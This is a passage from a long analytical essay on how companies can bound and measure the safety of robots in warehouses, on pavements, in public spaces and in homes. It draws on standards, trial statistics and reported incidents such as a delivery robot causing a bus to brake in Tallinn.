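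The 2025 edition refers to collaborative *applications* and avoids the older term "collaborative robot", because an arm that is safe on its own can be dangerous when it holds a knife. It sets more explicit reliability requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits, and it covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. It also incorporates earlier guidance on robots sharing space with people. A company can fence a robot off, slow or stop it as someone approaches, or limit its force so that a collision doesn't injure anyone.

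None of these measures depends on the robot's model making good decisions. If someone opens the gate of a fenced cell, an independent circuit stops the arm whatever command the model has issued. A company can therefore run a poorly understood model in a cell and still have strong reason to believe that people are safe, much as Bishop and colleagues suggested for vehicles on protected sites. The standard helps far less in judging whether the robot will pick the right part or damage it.

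The usual methods of stopping also work only if a machine stays where it is once it has braked or lost power. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It was a working draft in 2025, and ISO standards usually take about three years, so it would be published around 2028. In the meantime, a company that deploys humanoids has to make more of the safety argument on its own.

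### What to count instead of miles

Car safety can be measured per mile, but robots need different units for different kinds of failure. It is natural to count dropped or damaged goods per pick and falls per hour of walking. For collisions with people, the best unit is probably the *encounter*, each time someone comes within reach of the moving robot. A robot that completes a million picks behind a fence has had no encounters, so its record is no evidence of how safely it would work next to people.

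A company also has to decide what counts as a success. Yang and colleagues define the *safe-success rate* as the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose 1,000 picks turn out like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Part reaches the tote | 950 | 15 |
| Part does not reach the tote | 30 | 5 |

The completion rate is 96.5 percent and the safe-success rate is 95 percent. The difference is the 15 unsafe successes, in which the robot might have delivered the part after swinging it past someone's face. The 30 safe failures wasted time but hurt nobody, although a robot with too many of them would be useless.

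### A specification for a parts-picking robot

The next table describes a hypothetical robot with one arm on a wheeled base. It takes boxed parts from shelves, puts them in a tote and carries the tote to a conveyor. The limits are illustrative, and anything unlisted is outside the domain.

| Attribute | Permitted | Monitor | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | One model of arm, gripper, pads and camera, and one software version | Check of part numbers at start-up | Do not start |
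| Task | Pick a listed part, carry a tote | Orders from warehouse software only | Reject the order |
| Objects | 400 rigid boxed parts, 5 to 25 cm long, no glass or liquids | Barcode, and size measured by camera | Leave the part for a person |
| Payload | 2 kg in the gripper, 15 kg in the tote | Force sensor in the wrist, scale under the tote | Put the part back, stop loading |
| Contact | Up to 30 newtons against shelves and totes | Force sensor, read 1,000 times a second | Back off along the same path |
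| Attempts | Three per part | Counter | Skip the part and report it |
| Place | Four mapped aisles with a dry, level floor | Map, laser scanner, wheel slip | Set the load down and park |
| Speed | Arm 1 m/s, base 1.2 m/s | Independent speed limiter | Brake |
| People | Nobody inside the fence | Gate switch | Stop the arm and wheels, keep the grip |
| Network | Contact within the last two seconds | Signal from the server | Finish placing the part, then park |

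Yang and colleagues want more detail for each monitored condition than a table can hold, including how often the robot checks it, how quickly it must respond and who may resolve the problem. For payload, the wrist sensor might measure the weight 100 times a second. If the weight stays above 2 kg for a tenth of a second after the box leaves the shelf, the arm has one second to start lowering it. Only the shift supervisor can then return that part to the robot's list.

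The objects row needs two monitors because a returned box with a crushed corner can still have a barcode that matches a listed part, even though the gripper would be closing on a different shape. If the robot also measures each box and rejects any that differs from the catalogue by more than a centimetre, it will catch many damaged boxes without a list of every kind of damage. It would still miss a box that had kept its shape but become soggy underneath.

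Some problems build up without crossing any limit. If the robot needs more second attempts each day, the pads may be wearing smooth. Yang and colleagues include repeated replanning and declining grasp quality among the signs of a shrinking safety margin, so the company should track trends as well as individual alarms.

### From a fenced cell to shared aisles

Li and colleagues note that warehouses may contain moving people, shifting stock, unexpected obstructions and a mix of machines and workers. A fence keeps most of these away from the robot, so the company can introduce them one at a time.

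| Stage | What changes | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fenced cell, 50 kinds of part | Nothing yet | 30,000 picks without a drop |
| 2. Same cell, all 400 kinds | Objects | 30,000 more, spread across the new parts |
| 3. Scanners replace the fence, and the robot stops if anyone enters | People can walk in | Certified scanners, and 3,000 entries with a stop in time |
| 4. One shared aisle, at low speed, with a supervisor | The robot moves near trained staff | 3,000 encounters without contact |
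| 5. The same aisle without a supervisor | Nobody is watching | Continued monitoring, with a limit set in advance for returning to stage 4 |

At one pick a minute, five robots working eight-hour shifts would complete 30,000 picks in 13 working days. A single drop would raise the requirement to about 47,000 picks.

The test entries in stage 3 are weak evidence by themselves. They would show only that the robot fails to stop in time on fewer than one entry in 1,000, and with 20 entries a day that could still mean a failure every ten working weeks. Most of the confidence has to come from the engineering of the scanners, and the test entries mainly check that the scanners are installed correctly.

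In stage 4, speed determines whether people and the robot can share the aisle at all. Industrial safety engineers calculate the distance at which a robot must begin to stop, allowing for a person who keeps walking towards it:

distance = *v*(*r* + *s*) + *ur* + *b* + *c*

Here *v* is the person's walking speed, normally taken as 1.6 m/s, *u* is the robot's speed, *r* is its reaction time, *s* is its braking time, *b* is its braking distance and *c* is an allowance for measurement error. Suppose *r* is 0.2 seconds and *c* is 0.3 metres. At 1.2 m/s the robot might need 0.6 seconds and 0.36 metres to brake, so the distance is 2.18 metres. At 0.4 m/s it needs 0.2 seconds and 0.04 metres, and the distance falls to 1.06 metres.

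In a 3-metre aisle, a robot 0.8 metres wide leaves about 1.7 metres between itself and a person walking along the opposite shelves. At full speed it would have to stop whenever somebody passed, but at the lower speed it could keep working. A heavy tote lengthens the braking distance, so the company should measure that distance with the tote full.

### Humanoids at work

Humanoids have started with narrow jobs. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved totes commercially since June 2024 at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. It works in an area that people stay out of. Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved 100,000 totes there. That averages fewer than 300 per working day, so the robot was useful but did nowhere near all the work in the warehouse.

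The same month, Figure, another American developer, reported that its robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. Both jobs repeat one movement with a small set of objects in a fixed place, so they are close to stage 1 of the plan above.

Google DeepMind's trial with Mercedes-Benz used a more general model for a similarly narrow job. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced the model on 10 November. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes the trial as a proof of concept on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and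 hands, while another model kept track of the job. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time.

DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts this covered, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. The uncertainty in the success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 80 to 99.9 percent. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the interval runs from 94.6 to 97.1 percent.

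At an assumed pace of one bracket a minute, a 4 percent failure rate means about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift of 480 picks, or one every 25 minutes. If each container holds ten brackets and the failures are independent, about a third of the containers would have at least one failure. But "success" might refer to a whole container, in which case the failure rate per bracket would be about 0.4 percent, or two failures a shift.

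O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, argues that factory production managers want thousands of consecutive cycles without an unhandled error or a manual reset, because a dropped bracket can hold up the whole line. A robot that fails on 4 percent of its picks has less than a 2 percent chance of completing even 100 in a row. To have an even chance of completing 1,000, it would have to fail on less than 0.07 percent. A robot that notices a dropped bracket and picks up another delays production much less, so the company should count failures that need a person separately from those the robot handles itself.

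The 96 percent success rate also applies only to this task, not to the model in general. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid in 93 percent of attempts, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75 percent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent. In 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved performance considerably and that little of it was lost on the move to the real line. That is encouraging evidence about moving from practising a task to doing it in a factory, but it doesn't show how the robot would do with a different part or job.

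### Adding spoken instructions

The specification above accepts orders only from warehouse software. Letting staff give the robot spoken orders would be a large expansion, because the robot would then need to recognise requests it shouldn't carry out. For example, if a cell holds three types of bolt and someone says "put a bolt in tray 1", the robot would need to ask which type before acting.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, tests a method for deciding whether to execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. A language model's answers yield a probability that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The operator states how bad each mistake would be, and the program chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Derner uses these values:

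| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is 90 percent likely to be clear, 5 percent to be ambiguous and 5 percent to be unsafe. Executing it has an expected loss of 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.25. Asking has an expected loss of 1.0 and refusing 3.75, so the robot should ask. If the probabilities were 93, 5 and 2 percent, executing would have the lowest expected loss. A factory that considers unsafe actions even worse can raise the loss of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction without refitting anything.

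The calculation depends on how accurate the probabilities are. CATWAY has the model classify each instruction ten times and score its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk separately, then combines the results with a formula fitted to labelled examples. The scores are important because the ten answers are often unanimous. Using only the ten answers, two of the six model set-ups never executed a clear instruction.

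Derner fitted the formula to 432 household instructions, then tested it unchanged on 441 more household instructions, 181 for a fenced production cell and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation requests by other researchers. The table shows the average loss per instruction across the six set-ups, which used three small models, each with and without a reasoning step.

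| Method | Household | Production cell and delivery robot | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Rule that acts only if one condition remains plausible | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Model told the losses and asked for the best action | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Model simply asked to choose | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

A method fitted in homes still worked in a factory cell, at least in these tests. The descriptions of the new settings listed every object, while the household ones listed only those in view, so the lower losses in the new settings don't mean that factories are easier. The simpler rule in the second row, fitted to the same household data, did just as well outside the home. In the production cell alone, CATWAY had no statistically significant advantage over the methods that use the model directly. Derner also chose the final version after seeing test results, which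 makes the comparison somewhat less convincing.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any set-up, though the true rate for each set-up could still be as high as about 2 percent. The other methods also executed very few, so the test doesn't show that CATWAY is safer. CATWAY was also more cautious with clear household instructions, executing 72 percent of them, compared with 92 percent when the model was simply asked to choose. It needed eleven model responses for each decision instead of one.

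People may also disguise a dangerous request as an ordinary one. 凤凰网科技 reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of such attempts in DeepMind's test for robots, up from 82 percent for an earlier robotics model. Argon's score does not apply to the model that controlled Apollo's arms at Mercedes-Benz, which was a different one.

In Derner's tests, the models received accurate written descriptions of the scene, the people present and the safety rules, and no robot moved. A working robot has to build that description from its sensors, so it can injure someone the cameras missed while following an instruction that is safe according to the description. A company that adds speech to the picking robot should therefore keep the fence or scanners, limit requests to the 400 listed parts at first, and count misunderstood instructions separately from dropped boxes.

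## Robots on pavements and in other public places

A company that delivers groceries by robot along a pavement can't control the robot's surroundings the way a warehouse owner can by levelling the floor, choosing the stock and fencing people out. Many pavement robots started on university campuses, so their record shows what happens when a company moves a robot from a small, easy area to ordinary streets.

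### From campuses to city streets

Starship Technologies, founded in 2014 and based in Estonia, has the largest fleet. Its *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (April 2026) reported over 3,000 robots at around 300 locations in eight countries, and totals of 10 million deliveries and 22 million kilometres travelled. The robots make over 125,000 road crossings a day, or about 40 each.

The company describes this as Level 4 operation "without active human supervision". Under that description, staff could still help when a robot requests it, and the company doesn't say in its announcement how often that happens. If robots needed help at one crossing in 100, staff would handle 1,250 requests a day.

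Campuses were a sensible first domain because they have little fast traffic, many hungry customers and a single landowner who can grant or withdraw permission. But in June Starship Technologies (2026) announced a shift to grocery chains and hot food. King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*, reported that the company would move 1,200 robots from over 60 campuses to cities. Waymo kept its Phoenix service when it expanded to San Francisco, whereas Starship is giving up much of its original domain. Knutsson (2026), in *Starship delivery robots leave campuses for cities*, names crowded city pavements as a new challenge.

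Starship already had years of experience in European towns, but its totals don't separate town deliveries from campus ones, so outsiders can't tell how much of the record applies to a busy high street. The company also cites 97 percent approval among American students, which is a poor guide to how other people will react. Its Sheffield service stopped after about five months. Тітаренко's *Повстання проти машин* attributes this to vandalism and to residents' worries about privacy and jobs, problems that even perfect navigation might not have solved.

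Fleet size is a poor measure of exposure, as the American rival Serve Robotics illustrates. In its second-quarter results, Serve Robotics (2026) says it has deployed more than 2,000 robots, but an average of only 792, including indoor robots, made deliveries each day. Together they were available for 9,809 hours a day. About 500 of its robots are in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods, according to 中财网's *Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送* (2026). Serve cut its revenue forecast for the year from $26 million to between $9 million and $10 million after deliveries for Uber Eats fell short, so demand may limit its expansion before safety does.

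### Why low speed and weight matter

An anonymous company profile, *Starship Technologies*, gives the top speed of the company's robots as 6 km/h. If a loaded robot weighs 40 kg, it has about 56 joules of kinetic energy at that speed. A 5,000-pound car at 25 mph has about 2,500 times as much. The robot can also stop within about a metre, and it usually has a place to do so.

The case for a tight operational design domain is weaker for pavement robots than for driverless cars. A car company has to rule out most of the dangerous conditions beforehand, because the first failure could kill someone. A pavement robot that meets something unexpected can usually just stop, so its operator can let it work in more conditions that it hasn't met before and learn from the mistakes.

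The argument depends on the robot staying light and slow. Virginia's 2017 law limited delivery robots to 50 pounds and 10 mph. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allowed 550 pounds before cargo and 12 mph on pavements. A robot at those limits has about 65 times the kinetic energy of a 40 kg robot at 6 km/h. Companies also face commercial pressure to make robots faster. estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats Launch Autonomous Delivery Partnership* promises deliveries of up to 2 miles in under 30 minutes, but travelling 2 miles at 6 km/h would take 32 minutes.

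Stopping can also be dangerous. In October 2019 a wheelchair user at the University of Pittsburgh reported that a Starship robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed, leaving her in the road as the lights changed. The danger came from the traffic behind her, regardless of the robot's weight or speed. The university paused the trial.

### The Tallinn bus

The same thing happened on a larger scale in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. At about 6 p.m. a Starship robot delivering for the Bolt platform entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) gives the city transport company's figure of up to nine injured. All the energy that injured them came from the bus's own motion, so a lighter robot would have made no difference.

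Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported that the robot left before the police arrived. Starship replied, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, that the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. We would want a car to move out of the road too, but a robot that has been in a collision also needs a rule for how long to wait and whom to call.

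Starship attributed the mistake to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. That was quick and easy, but the explanation would apply to any junction with similar signals and a bright sign nearby, so the company should look for others like it. The clocks had also gone back the day before, which moved the evening rush into full darkness. The timing may be a coincidence, but a domain that includes "night" can suddenly contain much more traffic when the clocks change.

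Crossings therefore need much tighter limits than pavements. If Starship's robots entered one crossing in a million at the wrong moment, the fleet would do so every eight days. A company can reduce the risk by choosing routes with fewer crossings, or by having a person confirm the signal at difficult ones.

Slow robots can also do harm at emergency scenes. In September 2022 a Serve robot in Los Angeles crossed a police tape line outside a school after a false report of a shooting. Someone at the scene had lifted the tape for it, and a remote operator, who knew less about the scene than the people there, let it continue.

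### Permits, caps and bans

Some cities have set their own narrow limits. In December 2017 San Francisco capped testing at three robots per company and nine across the city. Toronto's council voted in December 2021 to ban delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes. A cap suits pavements because one parked robot is an inconvenience, but 20 on the same street take up much of the space. Serve or Starship would have no strong reason to include a cap in an operational design domain, since each robot might be working as designed.

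Britain is still deciding whether to allow delivery robots on pavements. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports that the robots operate in seven towns and cities, with London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham to follow. Living Streets, a charity that campaigns for pedestrians, wants them banned and complains that no laws govern their use. It cites a YouGov poll in which 60 percent of respondents said the robots should not be on pavements, but gives neither the sample size nor the dates.

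The Department for Transport replies that existing services work in partnership with local authorities. Both accounts could be right, since a council can agree to a service without any national standard for it to meet. The government plans to allow formal trials through its Regulating for Growth Bill, and local leaders would decide whether to hold them. This would give councils more say over pavement robots than Californian cities have over driverless cars. That seems reasonable, because pavement robots mainly burden the people who walk there, and councils know which pavements are already too narrow.

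Some American cities are exploring deals in which robot companies share data or help pay for better pavements, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). Wider pavements would help pedestrians and give the robots an easier operating domain.

### A library, a park and a station

Much less is publicly documented about robots that clean floors or talk to visitors than about delivery robots. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of laboratory and public performance. Between 2023 and 2025, a panel of experts in robotics, psychology, safety and business watched three robots work in Germany, first in controlled settings and then in public.

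| Robot and task | Controlled test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper, a humanoid that recommends books | University laboratory, 36% of the possible score | Duisburg city library, 43% |
| Angsa, which picks up small litter | Artificial lawn in Stuttgart, 7 items missed in each of two runs | Lawn in Munich, 16 of 23 items collected; gravel nearby, 15 of 15 |
| Adlatus, which sweeps floors | Closed-off part of a station underpass in Ulm, 19 of 20 items removed | Same underpass in operation, paper and broken glass removed but coffee smeared |

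The scores don't consistently fall in public, and there are too few trials to detect a fall reliably. Each of Pepper's scores comes from a single conversation, and even 15 successes in 15 trials on gravel are compatible with a true failure rate of 18 percent.

The causes of failure are more informative, because they changed with the setting. On the artificial lawn, most of the objects Angsa missed, such as rubber bands and cable ties, were unlike those it was built to collect. On the real lawn, it left litter behind because it was steering around people and because some bottle caps were embedded in the grass. In the library, background noise and an unstable network made Pepper misunderstand speech, and the robot couldn't tell a visitor where a book was. An engineer could have improved the laboratory scores without working on the problems found on the real lawn or in the library.

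Angsa's own log also shows that a company's figures can be misleading. It recorded 219 items in the run for which the panel had placed 23. Most of the rest was litter already on the lawn, but the robot had also counted rotten leaves as cigarette butts.

Industrial safety tests assume healthy adults who know about the machine, so the panel built dummies representing a five-year-old standing and squatting, a hiking pole and the thin chrome leg of a charcoal grill. Angsa's camera detected most of them but missed the grill leg. The camera isn't a certified safety device, so protection depends on a bumper that stops the robot on contact. The panel drove the robot into force-measuring devices at its normal speed of 0.3 m/s. It noted that the robot went faster under remote control and then exceeded the acceptable impact force. This suggests that the speed limit should apply whoever is driving.

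The panel ended its safety tests after the controlled stage, so the study has no safety results from public operation. Memmesheimer and colleagues say this was because the robots had not changed, but they also write that developers worked on the robots continuously and that nobody systematically recorded the software versions. Even with identical robots, moving from a cordoned area to a public lawn changed the domain, and repeating the tests would have been most useful then.

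### A domain for a station robot

Suppose a station operator wants a wheeled robot with one arm to pick litter off the concourse. The limits in the table are illustrative, and the table's third column matters more here than it did in the warehouse.

| Attribute | Permitted | Who controls it | Response outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped concourse, at least 2 m from stairs and platforms | Operator | Brake |
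| Hours | 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. | Operator | Return to the bay |
| Speed | Base 0.8 m/s, arm 0.3 m/s | Operator | Brake |
| Objects | Paper, cups and empty bottles on the floor | Passengers | Leave the object for staff |
| Crowding | At most one person per 50 m² | Passengers and the timetable | Park by a wall, clear of doors and ramps |
| Children | Any, if the robot can stop before contact | Parents, partly | Stop the base and arm |
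| Animals | None within 3 m | Owners, partly | Stop the base and arm |
| Interference | Nobody touching or blocking the robot | Nobody | Stop and call staff |

The operator can enforce the first three limits, but the robot can only detect and respond to breaches of the others. Robots already have difficulty telling objects apart. Memmesheimer and colleagues warn that a litter-collecting robot could pick up somebody's medical supplies, and an inhaler on the floor looks a lot like rubbish.

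**Crowding** is easy to define but can change faster than the robot can leave. Twenty people on a 1,000 m² concourse are at the limit. If a train brings 200 more, the density rises elevenfold within a minute or two, and the robot becomes an obstacle in the middle of the crowd. The operator can mostly avoid this by parking the robot before each arrival, though that might not work if a train is late.

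**Children** can't be excluded from a station, and a robot that tries to recognise them will sometimes fail, so treating everyone as a child is safer. In the stopping-distance formula for a shared warehouse aisle, a running speed of perhaps 3 m/s then replaces the walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes in 0.4, the distance grows from about 1.6 metres to 2.4.

A robot that moves only when nobody is within 2.4 metres will often have to stop in a crowd. The circle it needs clear covers about 18 m². If people are scattered at random, the circle is empty 69 percent of the time at one person per 50 m², but only 16 percent at one per 10 m². After the train arrives it is almost never empty, so the robot can hardly move. The alternative is to go so slowly that a bump does no harm, as Angsa does. That lets a robot work among more people, but it doesn't protect someone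 who trips over it.

Animals are a hazard that none of the panel's test pieces covered. A robot may detect a clear gap between a dog and its owner but miss the lead, which is even thinner than the grill leg that Angsa's camera missed. A robot could also frighten a guide dog from well outside the 3-metre limit, putting its blind owner at risk.

Deliberate interference is the hardest condition to set limits on. Unlike rain, it can become more frequent because the robot handles it badly. Once teenagers discover that a jacket over the camera stops the robot, they may do it every night. A year without interference on a campus is therefore weak evidence that people will leave the robot alone at a station. The operator can limit the robot's hours and keep staff nearby, but it can't test every trick in advance.

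Hospitals and care homes are somewhat easier, because the operator controls the building and can train the staff. In a care home, staff also know the residents and can keep a robot away from someone who tends to grab at it. But patients and residents are frailer than commuters, so a bump could break a hip. Serve, which bought the hospital-robot company Diligent Robotics in 2026, reports seven multiyear contract extensions and two new hospitals in the first half of the year. This suggests that customers find the robots useful, but doesn't show how often the machines get in a patient's way. Shops have the simplest option, which is to run the robot after closing time.

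## Robots in homes

Unlike a shop, a home has no closing time after which a robot can work away from people, and the robot may encounter children, pets and hot drinks. Homes also differ from one another far more than the streets a taxi company serves, so the usual way of setting operating limits works less well.

### Why a map isn't enough

Waymo maps a city once for its whole fleet, which spreads the cost of preparing a street over thousands of trips, whereas a map of a home serves one household. If an engineer needed a day to prepare each home, 10,000 homes would take 40 engineers about a year. Many of the maps would be out of date the next morning because somebody had moved a chair or left a school bag on the stairs. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes homes as cluttered, unpredictable places where earlier automation struggled.

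Home robots also benefit less from one another's discoveries. When one Waymo finds a flooded street, the company can route the others around it. When a robot finds a loose stair carpet, that gives no information about the stairs next door, although the robot's maker can use the case to improve the software.

A robot's location also does little to show how dangerous its task is. A robot might carry folded towels across a kitchen one day and a pan of hot oil along the same route the next. Map boundaries are still useful for stairs, bathrooms and rooms where someone is asleep, but the domain also has to specify which tasks the robot may do, which objects it may touch, how hard it may push and who has to be watching. The maker can't visit every home to check these limits, so it needs evidence that the robot copes with unfamiliar homes.

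### π0.5 in three unfamiliar homes

In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested a vision-language-action model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The model controlled wheeled robots with two arms. It first put the next step into words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produced the movements.

According to the company's paper, *π0.5* (2025), the training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes. The model also learned from fixed arms in a wider range of homes, laboratory robots, images and text from the web, and people who talked a robot through a chore.

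The researchers then took the robots to three new homes and had them put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes, and the researchers ran ten trials of each. They gave credit for partial success, so a robot that moved half the dishes scored about 50 percent. The paper reports consistent success in all three homes.

The researchers used mock kitchens and bedrooms to make comparisons repeatable. Physical Intelligence's summary, *π0.5* (2025), reports that the model completed 83 percent of subtasks in the standard test. It completed 94 percent when it had to put unfamiliar kinds of objects in a drawer, presumably because that task was easier. If a robot had an independent 83 percent chance of moving each of six dishes successfully, it would clear all six only about a third of the time.

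In the most important experiment for gradual expansion, the researchers trained versions of the model on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and gave each version the same amount of data so that only the variety differed. Performance in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms, which suggests that a maker may not need to collect data in each customer's home.

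Both versions did much worse without the other training data. A model can also match one trained in the test rooms and still fail often, since both could get stuck on the same stiff drawer. The paper lists problems with unfamiliar handles, cabinets that the robot physically couldn't open, and spills hidden behind the robot's arm. The robot also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

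Three homes is also a small sample. Even if a robot works in all three, it could fail in up to 63 percent of homes, at 95 percent confidence. More trials in the same three homes would hardly reduce that figure, because the uncertainty is about how the robot would perform in homes where it hasn't been tested.

### The strongest results of 2026

A newer model from the same company can attempt chores that nobody trained it to do. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot did part of the job after a few false starts, and did much better when a person coached it step by step. The company could then use the coaching to train it to do the job alone. The researchers searched the training data for air fryers and found two of the company's own episodes, in which a robot only closed an air fryer, and some episodes from an outside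 dataset.

This flexibility makes it hard to say what the robot's domain is. SAE's definition refers to conditions a system is "specifically designed" for, and nobody specifically designed π0.7 to use an air fryer. An owner who coaches a robot through a new chore can also widen its domain without anyone testing the result.

The highest success rates come from a single chore. The American start-up Sunday reported in July that its latest model folded laundry successfully in 99.1 percent of attempts in unfamiliar environments. The company's figures, as reproduced by humanoid.guide, cover 785 garments. The robot folded all 98 pairs of shorts and 309 of 312 T-shirts, but only 52 of 54 pairs of leggings and 18 of 19 blouses. With so few blouses, the true failure rate for them could be as high as 26 percent. At the overall rate, about one in eight 15-garment loads would contain at least one bad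 fold.

Sunday then put its robot, Memo, into 20 homes that were new to the robot. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that over several weeks Memo did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 garments, with no extra training for any home. It worked without *teleoperation* (remote control by a person) for 99.8 percent of the task time. Interventions lasted less than three minutes on average, and no hardware failed.

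If a garment takes two minutes, which is a guess, the robots worked for 62 hours and people controlled them for about seven minutes. So little human control is impressive, but it doesn't show how often the robots succeeded, because a robot can fold a shirt badly without help. Sunday also chose the households from a waiting list, so they may have been unusually patient or tidy. Even if Memo worked well in all 20 homes, it could still fail in up to 14 percent of similar homes.

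Results are far worse when robots do more varied work. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tests models that control humanoids, which have to move around as well as handle objects. In unseen scenes, the best model's average success rate was only 15.5 percent. The models also ranked differently on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so a company can't use results on familiar chores to pick the safest model for new ones.

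### Finishing a chore without doing harm

None of these figures measures how often the robot completed a task safely, so a robot could crack two dishes on the way to the sink and still score 100 percent. In the π0.5 experiments, the model sent commands to simple motor controllers with no separate collision detection. That may be acceptable with researchers standing by, but it would not be in a family kitchen.

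Memo's 121 jobs are also too few to establish much about rare injuries. Even if nobody was hurt, the injury rate could be as high as 2.5 per 100 jobs, or two or three injuries a year in a home that does two loads of laundry a week. The real rate is probably far lower because folding clothes is a gentle task, but the trial is too small to show that.

A home robot can also cause harm after it has finished a task, for example by leaving a tap running, a fridge door open or a toy on the stairs. A maker should therefore count these hazards as well as breakages, spills and contacts with people, and ask residents what they found later in the day.

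### Home robots in 2026

The best-known home humanoid is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year. Customers pay a $200 deposit, then either $20,000 or $499 a month. It is unclear how many people have one. *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) describes NEO as shipping to American homes, but in October *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) still described it as available for pre-order.

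A model handles some tasks for NEO, 1X's home robot, and remote operators do the rest. 钟 (2026) explains in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that 1X wants to get into homes early, collect data there and gradually make the robot more independent. Citing *Wired*, 钟 adds that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a video of NEO's new hands. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) was impressed by the hands but thought NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

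NEO's hardware does reduce some risks. Its fingers can sense a grape slipping, and the hand then supports the grape from below instead of squeezing harder. The robot weighs about 30 kg, so it would fall with about 265 joules of energy, less than half as much as a 70 kg humanoid. A fall could still badly hurt a toddler, and NEO can carry another 25 kg, which would nearly double the falling weight.

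Tau Robotics sells robot cleaning visits in San Francisco. Broderick (2026), in *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots*, reported that the company charges $30 an hour for robots that vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. People control the robots remotely for much of this work. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), the robot a reporter booked struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. A second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

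Tau's cofounder blamed the stalls on heat, which had shut down the remote pilot's equipment. The domain of a remotely controlled robot therefore has to include the pilot's equipment and connection. If a humanoid loses its pilot halfway up a staircase, it has to keep its balance by itself.

| Robot | How people get it | What it does by itself | What remote staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | Trial in 20 homes | Folds laundry | Step in for 0.2% of the task time |
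| NEO | Purchase or subscription | Some tasks | The tasks its model can't do |
| Tau's cleaner | $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, $100 for a single visit | Vacuums and mops, according to Tau | Many other tasks, such as making beds |

These arrangements resemble different stages of Waymo's order of entry. Most of Tau's work is like manual driving, because a person makes the movements and the company records them. Tau had done only a couple of hundred cleanings by November, and an accident-free record would mostly show how safely its pilots work. Memo's trial is much closer to driverless operation. NEO will switch between control by an operator and control by the model, so 1X should record separately what each did.

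Other products are also starting with laundry. Morgan (2026) reported in *Forget the LG CLOiD* that Weave Robotics was taking pre-orders for an $8,000 robot meant to fold laundry. Experts told CBS News that wider adoption of humanoids at home would take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*).

### Strangers looking through the cameras

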